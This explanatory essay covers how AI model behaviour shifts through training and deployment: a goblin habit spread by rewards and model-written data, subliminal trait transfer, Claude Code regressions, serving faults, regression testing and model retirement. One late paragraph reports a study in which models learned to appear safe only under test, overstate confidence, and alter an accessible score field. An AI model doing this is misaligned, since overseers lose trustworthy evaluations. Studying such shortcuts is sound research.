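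Suppose, as in replicator dynamics, that the reward multiplies by ten the odds that a Nerdy answer mentions a goblin, and that this effect carries over fully to ordinary prompts. If goblins start out in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of ordinary ones, the rates rise to about 9% and 0.1%. Both grow roughly tenfold, although the ordinary rate is still tiny. Learning to mention goblins more often everywhere, while hardly learning to reserve them for one personality, would therefore produce nearly equal proportional increases.

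This fits the CACE principle, because adjusting the reward for one personality changed the others through their shared weights. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with two markers, by contrast, the model used a phrase for only one kind of prompt after fine-tuning on examples that included it there and omitted it elsewhere. The Nerdy reward encouraged mentions of goblins in one setting, but OpenAI's account describes nothing comparable that discouraged them in others.

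The evidence for transfer is good but incomplete. Another change during the same training could have increased mentions of goblins both with and without the prompt. Training a second model without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI does not report doing so, and no outside group has access to the rewards or the training data.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

The habit could also spread through model-written training examples. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples in later fine-tuning. If the rewarded answers mention goblins more often, so do the examples, and the next round of training starts from a model that already uses the word more readily. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

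A hypothetical example shows how such a loop can continue after its cause is removed. Suppose people mention goblins in 1 of every 10,000 answers and the current model does so in 20. If half of the next model's fine-tuning examples come from people and half from the current model, 10.5 in every 10,000 mention goblins, and the next model learns to use the word at that rate. Reinforcement learning then triples the rate if the faulty reward is still in place, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

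| Goblins per 10,000 answers | Reward kept | Reward removed |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20 | 20 |
| Next model | 31.5 | 10.5 |
| Second model after that | 48.8 | 5.8 |
| Third | 74.6 | 3.4 |

With the reward in place, the habit grows because half of the training data is model-written and the reward triples the habit, and 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. Without the reward, the excess over the human rate only halves with each new model. Removing the reward and also deleting the goblin answers from the model-written half would work much faster, bringing the next model's rate down to about 0.5.

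OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality immediately reduced goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models in use. This drop could have happened without any change to the model's weights. The published shares imply that mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if the Nerdy users had simply received ordinary responses instead.

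GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. Correcting the reward and the data could help only models that had not already learned from the uncorrected versions. It is unclear from the account how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the old examples and how much, if any, came from the reward.

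OpenAI employees noticed the references to goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded by changing the model's instructions, as it had on the Sunday of the GPT-4o update. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the published instructions for Codex forbid talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The instruction suppresses the habit but does not remove it from the model's weights, and OpenAI has published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

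### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A filter for creature words works because the examples contain those words. It would not catch a trait that passes from one model to another through text that never mentions it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and even making puns about purring.

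Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Later work found it in a small Gemma model. The effect isn't needed to explain the goblins, since the next model could imitate the words in its fine-tuning data. But if other parts of the Nerdy style can pass between models this way, they could persist even if a filter removed every mention of goblins from the data.

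Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. If that is right, unrelated text may pose less risk to a company that adjusts all of a model's weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the results on GPT-4o depended on LoRA.

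The student may also acquire a trait different from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers a preference for one of four similar colours: red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. Early in training, the students changed in much the same way whichever colour the teacher preferred. Differences emerged later, and sometimes a related colour displaced the teacher's and stayed dominant. A developer who tested only for the original trait could miss this, just as a search for goblins alone would have missed the raccoons.

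In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model learns from the scores that a judge model gives its answers, and a hidden trait can pass through these scores as well as through text. The effect depends on details of training that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. In one experiment with a Llama model, the student's answers had shrunk to about 30 characters by step 80 when the reward was summed over an answer's tokens, but stayed near their original length, at about 79 characters, when it was averaged. With averaging, the model's behaviour also moved only a sixth as far from its starting point.

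The link between the scores and the trait can also change while the judge stays the same, because the student's answers change. In another experiment, a student wrote numbers that averaged 9.5 at first. Training lowered them to between 3 and 6, where the relationship between the scores and the trait was reversed. An audit of the rewards at the start of training, like the one that identified the Nerdy signal, might therefore give a different result from an audit near the end.

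### Predicting which traits will spread

OpenAI found the goblins' cause by working backwards from a habit that people had already noticed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework meant to measure directly the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has checked the framework on several models and training set-ups. Researchers have mostly debated changes in traits with qualitative arguments, and the group hopes that measurements will let them compare and test those arguments.

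*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore one such hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The essay compares two ways for a language model to score well: learning a separate skill for each training task, or reasoning in every task about what will earn a high reward. Suppose that progress on one task carries over to every other task at a tenth of its strength. With 21 equally strong tasks, a fully general habit such as reasoning about reward is reinforced three times as much as it would be by one task alone, because it gets the full effect of one task and a tenth of the effect of each of the other twenty. A skill that is useful only in its own task gets no such help. With enough tasks, the general habit can overtake the separate skills even if it was rare at the start.

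According to the essay, several of the assumptions are unrealistic. For example, the model adds up the transfer between tasks and treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not. The conclusion also requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer at least about as well as the separate skills do. The essay proposes testing this on small language models in which researchers can set or measure these quantities.

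Like the general habit, the goblins were encouraged across many kinds of task, since the Nerdy signal favoured creature words in about three-quarters of the datasets. But a goblin is a figure of speech and doesn't help a model solve anything, so the case is poor evidence about reward-seeking. It better supports the idea that a habit can spread widely when a reward favours it slightly in many places.

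Developers can also use this spread. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in subjects the training had not covered. The improvements held up when testers tried to undermine them.

Unwanted habits can be just as durable. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gave language models four test environments with small loopholes in the reward or the evaluation. The models learned to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test, overstate their confidence in answers, copy text that raised an automatic score, and alter a score field they could access. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or rose as the shortcut became more common, as ChatGPT's approval figures did in April 2025. Some of the shortcuts spread through further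 training or became harder to remove once learned.

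## Updates that reach other people's software: Claude Code and ChatGPT

The flattery and goblins appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. Many other companies run software that sends requests to a language model on a provider's servers, so the provider's changes affect that software too.

### What an application depends on

Suppose a shop uses a hosted model to answer customers' emails. Its program sends each email through the provider's API, the fixed format in which one program makes requests to another. The answer depends on the model's weights, the system prompt, and a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. It also depends on the software that selects how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, and on the serving software on the provider's machines, which picks each word from the probabilities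 that the model calculates.

A shop that uses the API directly writes its own system prompt and can set the reasoning effort. A finished product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes with its provider's choices for both, and an update can change them. The provider usually doesn't know which details its customers' programs rely on, so those programs resemble the undeclared consumers of a model's predictions.

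### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes. None of them altered a model's weights or the API, but they did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other developers use to build agents.

| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
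|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. The company has since called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". After more complaints, it restored high effort and chose an even higher setting for the new Opus 4.7.

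The bug came from an attempt to save computing. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, and Anthropic's servers temporarily store a processed copy of that history so that the next request takes less computing. After a long pause the copy is gone, and the servers have to process the whole history again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave an extreme example, reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation and uses a significant part of a usage allowance on one message. Engineers therefore meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour.

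Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn and kept only the latest block. Suppose the model has decided to leave a function alone because another program relies on it. A few turns later, the history still shows which files the model edited, but not why it left that function alone, so the model may change it after all. Users reported that the model was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also kept the servers from reusing their stored copies, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

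Anthropic wrote the instruction to be brief for Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. The model was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a request to run a command or edit a file) and to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The company doesn't say whether the drop was three percentage points or a relative fall. It says that the model's wordiness helps on hard problems, which may explain the harm, and that the instruction caused the harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

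### Why it looked like one vague decline

A programmer who had chosen high effort and never paused work for an hour would have noticed nothing before 16 April. A programmer who used the default effort and often left work overnight would have seen a small decline on 4 March, a larger one after 26 March and a recovery by 10 April. Colleagues who compared their experiences would have disagreed about when the trouble began and what it looked like. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

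The company missed the three problems for different reasons. Its tests showed a loss from medium effort, but it underestimated how much users would mind. Its evaluations of the brief prompt were too narrow. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Many staff also ran a different version from the public one. Even in the public version, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

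Some users normally worked in long-idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Users' records could also reveal a pattern that the company's averages did not. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, in which she found that Claude had shifted from reading code before editing it towards editing straight away. The published causes fit that pattern, though they don't confirm every claim in the audit.

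Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and release risky changes gradually. Gradual release would help most in separating the effects of overlapping changes. If a random tenth of users get a change and the rest do not, both groups experience everything else that happens that week, so a difference between them probably comes from that change.

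Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is accurate about the weights, but the company had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers when it lowered the default effort. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that saving money was the real motive for deleting old reasoning. Anthropic mentioned both shorter waits and lower costs for users, and the available evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

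### Faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults half a year earlier, in August and September 2025, in the machines and software that ran its models. Again, the models' weights had not changed.

Starting on 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at an error rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, if each were routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages tended to follow the first one to the wrong server, so some users were affected much more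 than others.

Another fault, a wrong setting on one type of chip, lasted from 25 August to 2 September. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The remaining fault resembles the case of the digit classifiers, whose mistakes cancelled out. Parts of the serving software calculated probabilities at different levels of precision and could identify different words as the most likely, so the most likely word sometimes dropped out. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words. Without it, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug's effect depended on details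 such as which calculations ran just before, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and develop evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

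### How GPT-4 changed in 2023

Arguments about whether models are getting worse go back at least to the summer of 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to four.

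*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but gave no evidence of lost ability. Many readers had taken the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Its first version had tested only prime numbers. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on such a test and 100% on a test of composites. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", without either doing the divisions needed to check.

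The 84% comes from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, on which the March version does look better than guessing. The choice of composites probably accounts for much of the difference, because the March version could spot those with small factors. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where roughly 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and more than half are even.

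The programming test is more useful to people who build software on such a model. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems directly to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The new version wrote better programs, but an application that ran its answers unaltered would have stopped working in most cases. A question-answering program built on GPT-4 instead improved, matching the right answer 1% of the time in March and 38% in June, largely because the March version had not kept to the format the program expected.

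James Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behaviour can do as much damage to dependent software as a loss of ability. At the time, Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was declining and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but he complained that OpenAI published no proper notes on what it had changed.

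### Complaints without a confirmed cause

The Claude Code complaints were well founded, but similar complaints about other products may not be. In autumn 2025, users said that OpenAI's Codex was deteriorating. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports for the Codex team that a week of full-time investigation found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarises long conversations when they fill the available space, and each summary lowered the quality of later work.

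Part of the change came from users, who were running more sessions long enough to need summaries and connecting more tools. This distribution shift would make the model seem worse even if the provider had changed nothing. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's head of Codex acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for 48 hours.

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra is much thinner. In September 2026, days after the model's release, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article a contributor uploaded to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reported widespread complaints that the model had become less intelligent. Users writing in Chinese said they were worst affected, and many believed OpenAI was passing their requests to cheaper models. The article presents a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software as the start of a fix, but its evidence is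 that some users felt an improvement.

It also recommends a web page that identifies a model from the "random" numbers it produces. The principle is sound because models differ in which numbers they favour, but an unusual result from three short challenges could also come from a changed setting or system prompt. A user who made a similar allegation about GPT-5.6 Sol in *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems* admitted that they could not verify how OpenAI routes requests. Misrouting can happen, as Anthropic's 2025 fault shows, but users can rarely prove or rule it out from outside. Users can learn a little more from a provider's notice. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened an incident for its API, titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The notice at first gave no cause and described the issue only as potential.

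### How many tests a small decline takes

Suppose that a model completes 80% of tasks and an update lowers this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% level of significance, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

independent tasks for each version. With 200 tasks each, the chance of detecting it is about 11%. An individual programmer who senses such a decline after a few dozen tasks may be right, but can't know it from those tasks.

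Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because hard tasks are then hard for both. If the versions differ in success on only 10% of the tasks, about 870 tasks are enough. Testing under the conditions that trigger a bug helps even more. If a bug lowers success from 80% to 60%, but only in the 10% of sessions that follow a long pause, the overall average falls by two points, which takes about 6,500 tasks per version to detect. A test made up entirely of such sessions needs only about 80 per version, and a test that includes none of them would never find the bug.

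### Fixed versions and their limits

Developers can often pin a model, which means requesting a dated version so that the provider's next release doesn't replace it automatically. Pinning protects them against new weights, but other things can change too.

| What changed | Example | Would a pinned model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Yes, until the provider retires the version |
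| Default setting | Claude Code's reasoning effort | No, but choosing the setting explicitly would |
| System prompt | Claude Code's length limits | No |
| Handling of the conversation | Claude Code's deleted reasoning | No |
| Serving software | Anthropic's 2025 routing error | No |

A developer who uses the API directly can control everything in the table except the serving software, but has to write and maintain the parts that a finished product supplies.

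To guard against the rest, developers need regression tests, which check whether software still does what it did before a change. These tests ordinarily require outputs to match exactly, but according to *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025), a language model never answers the same prompt in exactly the same way twice. The shop with the email program would have to check properties such as whether a reply contains the right order number and whether the next program can read it. It would also have to repeat each test to estimate how often it passes. About 30 repetitions per version are enough to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 60%.

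Xu and Wu (2026) did this on a large scale in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public test questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
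|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

This is prediction churn with the random variation largely removed. Even the upgrade that raised the mathematics score by seven points made the model reliably worse on 6% of the questions, and an application that depends on those questions does not benefit from the higher average. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels, their method found practically no reliable changes, so chance does not explain the changes they found between the real versions. However, they chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded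 and sometimes failed, so performance would probably change less in an application with easier work.

The last row shows the same kind of problem as the formatting marks from 2023. The loss of 3.9 points shrinks to 0.04 under a looser scoring rule that allows small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but a program that needs the exact format would fail more often.

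A staged rollout can catch problems that the tests don't cover. The shop might send 5% of its emails to the new model and compare the results with the old model's. At 1,000 emails a day, it would need about a month to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, assuming the shop can tell which replies succeeded. An even split would take six days but expose half the customers to the new model.

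### When the old model disappears

All of these precautions require the old version, which is available only for a limited time. According to Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises six months for most models, but as little as two weeks for previews. After the shutdown date, requests fail, and the developer can no longer roll back or run the two versions side by side.

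Kim searched the public code site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimates that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Two human reviewers judged that 40% of the genuine late changes repaired a failure, while the rest were planned updates or tidying up. The sample covers only public projects, many of which are probably less carefully run than commercial software, and misses any that never mentioned the old model's name.

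Developers tended to act earlier when they had longer notice. For Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late. For OpenAI's Assistants API, with a year's notice, 13% were late. Other factors also matter, since 97% of the changes away from one OpenAI preview model were late despite six months' notice. Moving off the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite code instead of just replacing a model name, which may have made them plan ahead.

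In about 8% of genuine migrations, the code turned the error into an empty result or an apology, so some failures went unnoticed. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the changes mentioned evaluating the replacement model or running a regression test. The changes were usually small, with a median of six added lines for applications that only send prompts. The median was 693 for applications built on a fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuning is lost along with the underlying model.

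### Moving prompts to a new model

A prompt adjusted to one model may not suit the next. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, a software company, handles this. Engineers run a set of trial tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until all pass. They then run regression tests on the current workload and add any new failures to the trial tasks. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure reduced this to a couple of weeks.

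Rewriting the prompt for a new model is not always worthwhile. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a Verint product that answers questions for customer-service staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tried the existing prompt on eleven other models. Two failed immediately because they could not reliably produce the required format. Several others answered more questions correctly than the old model, with the prompt unchanged or nearly so. For one of these, the researchers also tested prompts rewritten by hand or by automatic tools, and none was clearly better on both Verint's own questions and a public test set. One tool's prompt seemed to help on Verint's questions but did worse on the public set.

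To save labour, another language model graded most of the answers, and the researchers corrected for its mistakes. On Verint's questions, the grader accepted 90.5% of the answers that people judged correct, but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If a share c of the answers is really correct, the grader will therefore accept

0.905c + 0.375(1 − c) = 0.375 + 0.53c.

If the grader accepts 80% of the old model's answers and 85% of the new one's, the true shares are about 80% and 90%, so the grader's errors hide almost half of the improvement. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates, and with so few hand-graded answers, the second rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%. Casey and colleagues included this uncertainty in the final comparison and rejected any model that was not clearly better than the old one.

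Such a comparison needs the old model's answers. A team that saves them before the shutdown, along with the prompts and settings that produced them, can judge a replacement against them later, but it can't find out how the old model would have answered a new question.
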